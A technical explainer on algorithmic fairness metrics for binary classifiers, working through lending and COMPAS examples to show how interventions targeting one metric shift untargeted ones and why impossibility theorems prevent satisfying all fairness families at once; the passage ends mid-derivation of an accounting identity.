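# Do fairness interventions improve the fairness metrics they do not target?

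## Fairness metrics, interventions and the question of spillover

Fairness interventions are methods for reducing differences in how a classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women or older and younger applicants. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who will default, or defendants who will reoffend and those who will not. Lenders, courts and employers act on these predictions, and a classifier trained on unequal data tends to make unequal predictions.

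*Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) counted 45 fairness metrics in AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM. An intervention usually targets one metric, and published results on whether the others also improve are mixed. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight interventions to 32 prediction tasks and found that three common metrics tended to move together. *MIFair* (2026), using US census data, nearly eliminated one gap between groups but widened the gap in selection rates.

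### One decision, two groups

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on 2,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that is used to group people when measuring fairness. Suppose also that the bank learns whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected, which real lenders rarely do. Each applicant then falls into one cell of a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with true outcomes. The figures are invented.

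| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 true positives | 100 false positives | 280 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Rejected | 120 false negatives | 300 true negatives | 120 false negatives | 510 true negatives |

Nearly every group metric comes from dividing some of these cells by others. The rates below use TP, FP, FN and TN for the four kinds of cell.

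| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 29% | 19% | 10 points |
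| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all | 22% | 21% | 1 point |

The base rate describes the applicants and does not depend on the bank's decisions. The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers who get one. Precision and the false omission rate are instead calculated among applicants who received the same decision. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the false omission rate is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. Some studies report complements, such as the false discovery rate (one minus precision), but this does not change the size of the gap.

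A "positive" in this example is favorable to the applicant. In a bail risk score, it usually means a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive may keep someone in jail. Some studies of the same criminal-justice data instead treat "will not reoffend" as the positive class, which turns every false positive into a false negative. Comparing results across papers therefore requires first checking which outcome each paper counts as positive.

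### Three families of metrics

A fairness metric compares one or more of these rates across groups, and it improves when the absolute gap shrinks. Most group metrics belong to one of three families: independence (Ŷ ⊥ A), separation (Ŷ ⊥ A given Y) and sufficiency (Y ⊥ A given Ŷ). Here A is the group, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the prediction and ⊥ means statistical independence.

Independence requires equal predictions across groups, regardless of the true outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision this is demographic parity, or equal selection rates, and its gap is also called the statistical parity difference. The bank's gap is 21 points. Some studies instead use the ratio of the selection rates and call it disparate impact, which here is 37/58, or about 0.64. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. A bank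 could satisfy it by approving qualified people in group A and unqualified people in group B, as long as the approval rates matched. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A bank that foresaw every repayment would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

Separation requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. In the binary case, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, a condition called equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions. Both treat the recorded outcome as the true one, so any bias in the records carries over into the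 measurement.

Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, that means equal precision and equal false omission rates. Predictive parity requires only equal precision. For scores, the usual condition is calibration within groups, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have a positive outcome in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser version in which the share must be the same in every group but need not match the score. She also points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once a threshold is applied, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold.

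The best-known dispute between these families concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported that predictions of reoffending came true about equally often for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%). But among people who did not reoffend, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. ProPublica took this gap in error rates as evidence of bias, while Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended the score by pointing to predictive parity. Chouldechova confirmed both patterns in the data, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She also proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot have equal precision,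 equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once.

The error-rate gap, the difference between groups in the share of all predictions that are wrong, fits none of the three families. It combines false positives and false negatives, so a group difference in one can offset a group difference in the other. The bank approves a larger share of group A's defaulters and rejects a larger share of group B's good borrowers, yet the two groups' overall error rates are within one percentage point of each other.

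*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups and holds that similar individuals should receive similar predictions. Applying it requires a measure of who counts as similar for the task at hand, which is often hard to agree on.

The abbreviation EOD often causes confusion because papers use it for two different metrics. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, use it for the equalized odds difference, which involves both true and false positive rates. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) uses it for the equal opportunity difference, which involves only true positive rates. An intervention can reduce one and increase the other, so two papers that both report a better EOD may have found different things.

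*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) uses the name EOD for the average of the true positive and false positive gaps, which most other studies call the average odds difference. It averages the gaps with their signs, so gaps of +10 and −10 points average to zero, which counts as perfect fairness. Averaging absolute values avoids this problem.

### Where interventions act

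Deleting the protected attribute from the data seldom fixes unfairness, because other features carry much of the same information and a classifier can reconstruct the attribute from them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that act on the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues that found 123 publications on the first type, 212 on the second and 56 on the third, with some overlap.

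Pre-processing changes the training data before any model learns from it. A developer might give some records more weight, resample the groups, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership. Any learning algorithm can use the modified data. The drawback is that these changes affect the model only indirectly, so the developer has to train it to see their effect.

In-processing changes the training procedure, usually by adding a penalty or constraint so that training optimizes for both accuracy and a fairness goal. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), these methods typically achieve the best trade-off between the two. But they need access to the training process, and many work only with particular kinds of model.

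Post-processing adjusts a model's predictions without changing the model, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. It suits systems that an organisation has bought or already deployed and cannot retrain. Many such methods require each person's group membership when the decision is made, and two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

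### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on these methods reuse a handful of public datasets. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work showing that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. Their own study used five, whose sizes after cleaning are listed below.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Outcome to predict |
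|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census) | 45,222 | Sex, race | Income above $50,000 a year |
| COMPAS (Broward County, Florida) | 6,167 | Sex, race | Reoffending within two years |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Sex, age | Good or bad credit risk |
| Bank Marketing (a Portuguese bank) | 30,488 | Age | Subscribing to a term deposit |
| MEPS (2015 US medical survey) | 15,830 | Race | High use of health care |

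Base rates in these data can differ widely between groups. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, and that difference alone largely determines which metrics can improve together.

Two of the datasets need particular care. German Credit is small, and a model that approves nearly everyone leaves very few rejected people for calculating a false omission rate. When Majumder and colleagues trained an ordinary model on it 25 times, the median selection rate was 94.5% and the gap in false omission rates had an interquartile range of 50 points, so a change in that gap on this dataset is almost uninformative. For COMPAS, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error substantially affects precision but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates,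 so COMPAS results about sufficiency are less reliable than those about separation.

Newer studies have begun to add larger, more recent data. Kenfack and colleagues built 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey by combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states, and supplemented them with six older benchmarks.

### Target metrics and spillover

An intervention's target metric is the one it is designed or configured to improve. Some methods let the user choose the target. For example, one post-processing method in AIF360 can target statistical parity, average odds or equal opportunity. Every metric other than the target is untargeted, and spillover is the change, for better or worse, that the intervention causes in an untargeted metric.

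In an experiment by Majumder and colleagues on COMPAS, reweighing improved some fairness metrics it did not target and worsened others. Reweighing is a pre-processing method that weights the training records so that group and outcome are no longer associated, which makes demographic parity its natural target. The positive class was "did not reoffend." The median gap in selection rates fell from 26.4 points to 4.9. The gap in true positive rates fell from 27.3 points to 0.4, the gap in false positive rates from 18.6 to 1.4, and the error-rate gap from 3.3 to 1.6. But the precision gap grew from 4.0 points to 13.8, and the false omission gap from 6.7 to 11.3.

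Whether such a result counts as a success depends on which of three questions the reader is asking, and papers that report "improved fairness" do not always distinguish between them.

*An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) defines intervention effectiveness as how well a method achieves its chosen fairness goal. On COMPAS, reweighing clearly improved the metric it targeted.

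The question of spillover is whether an intervention also improves the metrics it does not target. Here, three of the untargeted gaps shrank and two widened.

Judging whether every metric reached an acceptable level requires a threshold. AIF360 supplies a conventional one, which counts a difference of up to 10 points in either direction as fair. Before reweighing, the gaps in selection, true positive and false positive rates were outside this range. Afterwards, all three were inside it, but the gaps in precision and false omission rates, both acceptable at the start, had moved out. The number of metrics outside the range fell from three to two, even though precision had become less fair.

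A targeted metric can also improve and still be unacceptable. On a heart-disease dataset of 297 patients, reweighing cut the selection-rate gap from 35.6 points to 28.9, still almost three times the limit. The limit is a convention, and whether a metric passes can depend on whether the two groups' rates are subtracted or divided. AIF360 treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. On a dataset of student grades, Majumder and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups' false omission rates was within the accepted range but their ratio was not.

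## How changing one metric changes the others

The rates in a group's confusion matrix cannot all change independently. The four cells, as shares of the group, must add up to one, and the classifier does not affect the base rate, so an intervention has only two numbers per group to change. The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are a convenient pair because they and the base rate determine every other rate. An intervention that changes either one to improve its target metric also changes other rates, by amounts that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

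### The identities

Let p be a group's base rate. The people a classifier selects are either true positives, who make up p·TPR of the group, or false positives, who make up (1 − p)·FPR. Adding them gives the selection rate:

selection rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Precision is the true positives' share of that total:

precision = p·TPR / selection rate

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use these two relations to work out what equality in one metric implies for another. Counting the classifier's mistakes in the same way gives two more:

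false omission rate = p·(1 − TPR) / (1 − selection rate)

error rate = p·(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)·FPR

Chouldechova links the false positive rate directly to precision. Among selected people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − p)·FPR / (p·TPR). By the definition of precision, it is also (1 − precision) / precision. Equating the two and solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

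The miss rate, or false negative rate, is 1 − TPR. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

Changing one metric has a more predictable effect on some metrics than on others. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) shows that with group sizes and base rates fixed, demographic parity and equalized odds are linear conditions on the cells of the two confusion matrices, while equal precision and equal false omission rates are quadratic. Raising a group's TPR by 10 points raises its selection rate by p × 10 points whatever its current rates, but the effect on its precision depends on those rates.

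### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 50% would repay, and in group B, 20% would. The lender changes only its decisions for group B, to achieve either equalized odds or demographic parity. The figures are invented, but a lower approval threshold for group B could produce either change.

| Rate | A | B at the start | B under equalized odds | B under demographic parity |
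|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 38.75% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 50% | 38% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Error rate | 20% | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Subtracting B's rates from A's gives the gaps, in percentage points. A negative number means that B has the higher rate.

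| Gap (A minus B) | Start | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 0 | −19 |
| Precision | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| False omission rate | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Error rate | 4 | 0 | −12 |

Enforcing equalized odds improves some of the metrics it does not target and worsens others. The selection gap shrinks by 12 points and the error-rate gap disappears, but the gaps in precision and false omission rates widen. Demographic parity does worse on the metrics it does not target. Only the TPR gap shrinks in absolute terms, and it changes sign, so good borrowers in group B are now more likely to get a loan than good borrowers in group A. The FPR and error-rate gaps also change sign, and both are larger than before.

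Lowering the approval threshold for group B reduces its precision and its false omission rate. Both were already lower than group A's, so both gaps widen. To reach equalized odds, the lender approves another 120 people from group B, of whom 40 would repay. That one-third repayment rate is lower than the 60% among people it had already approved, so precision falls. It is also much higher than the 10% among rejected applicants, so removing these people from the rejected pool lowers the false omission rate. To reach demographic parity, the lender approves 180 more people, of whom only 30 would repay, and both gaps widen further.

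A numerical example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same pattern, using a calibrated score and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.5, the groups have similar precision (73% and 69%) but different false positive rates (26.7% and 9.3%). Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 almost achieves equalized odds. By the identities, it also cuts the selection gap from about 29 points to 8 and widens the precision gap from about 5 points to 19.

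### The part of the selection gap that comes from base rates

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the selection gap into three parts:

selection gap = p_A × TPR gap + (1 − p_A) × FPR gap + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The first two parts come from treating people with the same true outcome differently. The third comes from the difference in base rates, multiplied by how well the classifier separates good from bad borrowers in group B. For the lender, in percentage points:

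| | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap | From base rates | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Demographic parity | −7.5 | −9.4 | 16.9 | 0 |

Equalized odds removes the first two parts and leaves the third. Demographic parity requires all three to sum to zero, so the first two must add up to a negative number that cancels the third. To achieve this, the lender must approve group B's good borrowers, its bad borrowers or both at higher rates than group A's.

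If group B's base rate were also 50%, the third part would be zero. The starting gaps would be 15 points in selection rate, −6 in precision, −11 in false omission rate and −5 in error rate. Moving B to a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% would then close every gap in the table, because two groups with the same base rate, TPR and FPR have the same proportions in their confusion matrices. Lowering B's threshold would help precision parity here, because B would start with the higher precision.

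Demographic parity does not guarantee equal true positive rates, even when base rates are equal. Rivas and Frank prove this with a construction that, in its extreme case, selects exactly the actual positives in one group and exactly the actual negatives in the other. If both base rates are 50%, this classifier selects half of each group, but its true positive rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

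### Overshooting

A gap overshoots when an intervention pushes it past zero, so that the group that had the lower rate now has the higher one. The lender's TPR and FPR gaps both reach zero while the selection gap is still 18 points. If the lender lowers B's threshold further to shrink the selection gap, the TPR and FPR gaps overshoot. Halving the original selection gap, from 30 points to 15, would be enough to cause this.

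A TPR gap reverses only if the disadvantaged group's TPR rises relative to the other group's by more than the initial gap. In the lender's case, B's TPR rises by 35 points and A's stays the same, so the gap goes from 20 points to −15.

Rivas and Frank observed such reversals between men and women on the Adult dataset. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to provoke mistakes, and compared models with and without a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. In a small neural network, the limit cut the selection gap from 18.3 points to 10.0, and the model still selected men more often. But the TPR gap went from 8.7 points in men's favor to 8.7 in women's, so a table of absolute gaps would show almost no spillover.

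In their logistic regression model, the selection gap fell from 18.5 points to 9.1 and the TPR gap went from +17.3 to −3.0. The TPR gap became much smaller in absolute size and reversed slightly. These figures are averages over three runs, and the TPR gaps had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across runs, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker for this model than for the neural network.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal in student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a model that predicts which students will succeed, so that advisers can contact the others. One post-processing method they tested sets a separate threshold for each group, aiming for a 50% positive prediction rate in both. The table compares international with domestic students. Its last two rows are calculated from the published rates using the identities.

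| Gap (international minus domestic, in points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | +16 | −3 |
| True positive rate | +6 | −13 |
| False positive rate | +13 | −8 |
| Precision | +10 | +9 |
| False omission rate | −2 | +29 |

The targeted selection gap shrank from 16 points to 3, and the FPR gap also narrowed. But the TPR gap more than doubled in absolute terms, and the false omission gap grew to 29 points. About 75% of the international students whom the adjusted system flagged as at risk would have succeeded, compared with 46% of the flagged domestic students. Solving the selection-rate identity for p gives base rates of about 84% for international students and 66% for domestic students, both before and after the intervention, as expected when only the predictions change.

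This method made the model stricter for both groups, whereas the lender became more lenient toward one. The precision gap narrowed slightly instead of widening, so whether an intervention narrows or widens that gap depends on how it reaches parity.

### What arithmetic forces and what depends on the classifier

When base rates differ between groups, equalized odds determines the direction of several other gaps. Garg and colleagues show that the gap in selection rates must equal (TPR − FPR) × the difference in base rates. This gap cannot be zero if the classifier does better than chance, and Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that it cannot exceed the difference in base rates. The group with the lower base rate must also have lower precision if there are any false positives, and a lower false omission rate if there are any false negatives.

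Whether these outcomes are improvements depends on the classifier's original metrics. The lender's selection gap fell from 30 points to 18, but if it had started at 5, equalized odds at the same TPR and FPR would have raised it to 18.

The error-rate gap is less constrained. Zhao and colleagues show that, under equalized odds, it equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the FPR and the miss rate. The lender's gap fell to zero only because both rates were 20%. If the lender had instead moved group A to group B's original TPR of 60% and FPR of 10%, it would also have satisfied equalized odds, but the error-rate gap would have grown from 4 points to 9. The selection gap would have fallen further, to 15 points, and the false omission gap would have doubled to 21.

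Demographic parity forces at least one of the TPR and FPR gaps to favor the group with the lower base rate, provided the classifier beats chance in that group. Which gap favors that group depends on how informative the scores are. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) explain this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* with a graph of TPR against FPR. For a group with base rate p, all points with the same selection rate lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p, which is −1 for group A and −4 for group B. The group's ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR its scores give at each threshold. The point where the curve crosses the line gives the group's error rates at that selection rate.

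At a 50% selection rate, group B has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 38.75%. If the scores were less informative, these might instead be 80% and 42.5% at the same selection rate. The TPR gap between the groups would then be zero, and the FPR gap alone would offset the difference in base rates.

Demographic parity also limits precision. If the lender approves half of group B and only 20% of the group would repay, precision in B cannot exceed 40%, even if the lender finds every good borrower. With group A's precision at 80%, the gap must be at least 40 points. Garg and colleagues show that equal precision and equal selection rates are possible together only if the ratio of the groups' TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. In this example, group A's TPR would have to be 40% or less.

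More accurate predictions make other combinations possible. If the lender could identify 80% of group B's good borrowers with an FPR of only 5%, B's precision would rise to 80%, closing the TPR and precision gaps. The FPR gap would still grow, from 10 points to 15. No threshold on B's existing scores could achieve this, because finding even 60% of the good borrowers with those scores results in an FPR of 10%. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) generalizes the connection with an equation linking a classifier's accuracy to its gaps in precision and in false omission, true positive and false positive rates.

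Less accurate predictions can also close a gap. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that degrading risk estimates for Black defendants can, in some circumstances, lower their false positive rate to match that of white defendants. The court then detains Black defendants who are not the riskiest. The false positive rate can even fall when the court detains the same people as before. If more people who will not reoffend enter the pool and the court releases them, the rate falls because there are more non-reoffenders but no more false positives. This also changes the base rate, so a before-and-after comparison isolates an intervention's effect only if both measurements cover the same population.

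## Why no method can guarantee every notion of fairness

When base rates differ between groups, no useful classifier can fully satisfy any two of the three families of fairness metrics at once, except that a perfect classifier satisfies both separation and sufficiency. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers studying educational and employment tests had shown by the 1970s that several definitions of fairness conflict, and that the COMPAS dispute revived the subject in 2016.

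Each of the three conflicts can be proved in a few lines using only the identities that link a group's rates. The proofs assume a yes-or-no outcome and two groups whose base rates, p_A and p_B, differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Independence and separation

Separation gives both groups the same TPR and FPR, so the gap between their selection rates is (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR), as Garg and colleagues showed. Independence requires this gap to be zero. Because the base rates p_A and p_B differ, TPR must equal FPR. The classifier then approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

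Bargh and colleagues give a mortgage example of such a classifier. A third of 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the classifier preselects 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who did not, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But among the people it preselects, 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers repaid, the same shares as among all applicants in each group, so it does no better than selecting applicants at random.

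The same argument applies to a score at each threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola extend it to features. Some pre-processing methods try to rewrite the features so that any model trained on them will be fair. To do this, the new features must hide group membership both overall and among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, features that do this perfectly contain no information about the outcome.

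### Independence and sufficiency

Everyone with a positive outcome is either selected or rejected, so a group's base rate is a weighted average of its precision and its false omission rate:

base rate = selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × false omission rate

Independence makes the selection rates equal, and sufficiency makes the precisions and the false omission rates equal. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption. Even a perfect classifier violates independence, because it selects each group at its own base rate. A useless classifier, such as one that approves every loan applicant, violates sufficiency, because its precision in each group equals that group's base rate.

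Predictive parity is only half of sufficiency, and it can coexist with demographic parity. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, with base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, approves 200 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, and 120 of them repay in each. Selection rates and precision are now equal, so the whole difference in base rates falls among the rejected applicants. In group A, 380 of the 800 rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with 80 of the 800 in group B, which gives false omission rates of 47.5% and 10%.

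### Separation and sufficiency

Rewriting precision and the false omission rate as odds isolates the effect of the base rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

false omission rate / (1 − false omission rate) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)

Under separation, the last factor in each line is the same for both groups, while p/(1 − p) differs. Precision can therefore be equal only if the TPR or the FPR is zero, and the false omission rates can be equal only if the TPR or the FPR is 100%. Only a perfect classifier and one that is wrong about everybody meet both conditions.

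Chouldechova derived the conflict from precision alone, which leaves one more exception. A very cautious lender might approve 30% of the good borrowers in each group and none of the bad ones. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 30%, a false positive rate of zero, and a precision of 100%. But if their base rates were 50% and 20%, their false omission rates would be 41% and 15%.

Moving the threshold did not resolve the conflict for COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as higher risk, and some critics thought 7 was a better cutoff. Chouldechova found that precision was roughly equal between groups at every cutoff from 4 upward, but error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs.

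She also calculated how an error-rate gap would affect defendants under a simple sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With the rates ProPublica reported (45% and 23%) and penalties ten months apart, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.2 months longer on average.

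Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the conflict for scores, using a weaker condition than separation. In addition to calibration within groups, they require only that the two groups have the same average score among people with positive outcomes and the same average among people with negative outcomes, so the full distributions of scores may differ.

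Let x be the average score of people with negative outcomes and y the average score of people with positive ones. A group's overall average score is (1 − p)x + p·y. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate, since a person's score is the share of people with that score whose outcome is positive. So in each group:

(1 − p)x + p·y = p

For the lender's group A, where p is 50%, this simplifies to x + y = 1. For group B, where p is 20%, it becomes 4x + y = 1. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1. Every bad borrower must therefore have a score of 0 and every good borrower a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates.

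### One equation behind the three conflicts

Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, use mutual information to measure departures from each family. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The departure from independence is the information that the decision gives about the group. The departure from separation is the information that the decision still gives about the group once the outcome is known, and the departure from sufficiency is the information that the outcome gives about the group once the decision is known.

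The decision and the outcome together reveal a certain amount about the group. Counting the decision's contribution first gives the departure from independence plus the departure from sufficiency. Counting the outcome's contribution first gives the information in the outcome plus the departure from separation. The totals must match:

independence + sufficiency = separation + information in the outcome

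The last term depends only on the population, and it is zero only if the base rates are equal. For the lender it is 0.073 bits. The departures below come from the lender's original decisions and its two earlier interventions.

| Departure, in bits | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Equalized odds | 0.024 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.029 | 0.102 |

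In every row, the departures from independence and sufficiency add up to 0.073 bits more than the departure from separation. They therefore cannot both be zero, and their sum is smallest when separation holds. Reaching equalized odds reduced the sum from 0.092 bits to 0.073, although sufficiency got worse. Demographic parity raised it to 0.102. These measures cannot be negative, so a gap favoring one group never offsets a gap favoring the other. But they are averages over people, so a large disparity in a small group adds little to them.

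Benger and Ligett also found that no predictor can satisfy sufficiency if its features carry less information about the group than the outcome does. Deleting the protected attribute and everything correlated with it can cause this, because no score based on the remaining features can account for the groups' different repayment rates. If the features capture everything the group reveals about the outcome, sufficiency is possible, and the best achievable combinations of separation and sufficiency form a convex curve. Giving up a little sufficiency can then bring a relatively large gain in separation.

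### What the theorems leave open

All three conflicts disappear when two groups have equal base rates. A classifier with the same TPR and FPR in both groups then satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency, and so does a score that assigns everyone the base rate. When base rates differ, perfect prediction removes only the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

The conflicts also arise when the criteria are applied to the same set of predictions. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2020 result by Reich and Vijaykumar that a score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. A lender can achieve this by keeping a calibrated score and setting a separate threshold for each group, but the decisions themselves will still fail sufficiency.

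Outside these exceptions, no method can guarantee all notions of fairness at once, whether it changes the data, the training or the outputs. Near-misses are limited too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score comes close to meeting their three conditions, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for independence and separation that is easy to apply to a yes-or-no classifier. In each group:

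selection gap + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

In the lender's group A, TPR − FPR is 0.6, and the base rates are 30 points apart, so the two gaps on the left must add up to at least 18 points. At the start they added up to 50, with 30 points in selection and 20 in TPR. Equalized odds reduced the sum to exactly 18, and demographic parity reduced it to just under 19. The conflict between the two families therefore accounted for only 18 of the original 50 points.

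Existing methods often leave similar room for improvement. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of model that rewrite features to hide group membership, using Adult, COMPAS and California census income data. Most of the resulting classifiers had gaps considerably larger than the minimum that the bound allows for the predictive information they retained.

The theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but they allow several gaps, or even all of them, to narrow at the same time. Suppose the lender obtains better data on both groups and its model improves as follows, with base rates still at 50% and 20%.

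| Rate | A before | B before | A after | B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 50% | 21% | 30 | 29 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 90% | 85% | 20 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10 | 5 |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 90% | 81% | 20 | 9 |
| False omission rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 10 | 6 |
| Error rate | 20% | 16% | 10% | 7% | 4 | 3 |

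All six gaps shrink, but none reaches zero. Several methods aim for this kind of joint improvement, including those in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025). *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows how much it helps to allow a small gap in each metric.

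Even when base rates are equal, meeting a list of fairness criteria does not prove that a classifier treats the groups alike. This result is the Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola. Many criteria compare the two groups' averages of some function of people's features. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. The proof represents the difference between the groups' features as a vector and each criterion as a direction, and a classifier meets a criterion when the two are perpendicular. If the groups differ at all, a classifier can meet every criterion on a finite list and still fail the one whose direction matches the difference vector.

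That last test may compare something nobody would consider a fairness issue, so the theorem is a reason to distrust certificates but is not evidence of harm. The undetected difference can also be tiny. On COMPAS, it became too small to measure after the two most informative criteria were applied, both of which the method had derived from the data.

### The accounting identity

The impossibility theorems describe what happens when gaps are exactly zero. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation for how large the gaps must be when they are not zero. The equation applies to a globally calibrated score, meaning that, for example, 70% of all people who score 0.7 have a positive outcome. The score does not need to be calibrated within each group.

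Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), Z the score and G the group (1 for A and 0 for B). The equation adds two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration compares the groups' rates of positive outcomes among people with the same score. Imbalance compares the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each comparison is weighted by the share of the population it covers, multiplied by the fractions of those people who are in group A and in group B, so a score that only one group receives has zero weight. With these weights, miscalibration equals E[Cov(Y, G | Z)], the average covariance between outcome and group among people with the same score, and imbalance equals E[Cov(Z, G | Y)].

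The derivation uses the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of two variables into the average covariance within the levels of a third variable and the covariance between their averages at those levels. Splitting the covariance of outcome and group by score gives:

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(E[Y | Z], E[G | Z])

Global calibration means that E[Y | Z] is just Z, and the last term then equals Cov(Z, G). Splitting that covariance by outcome gives:

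Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y])

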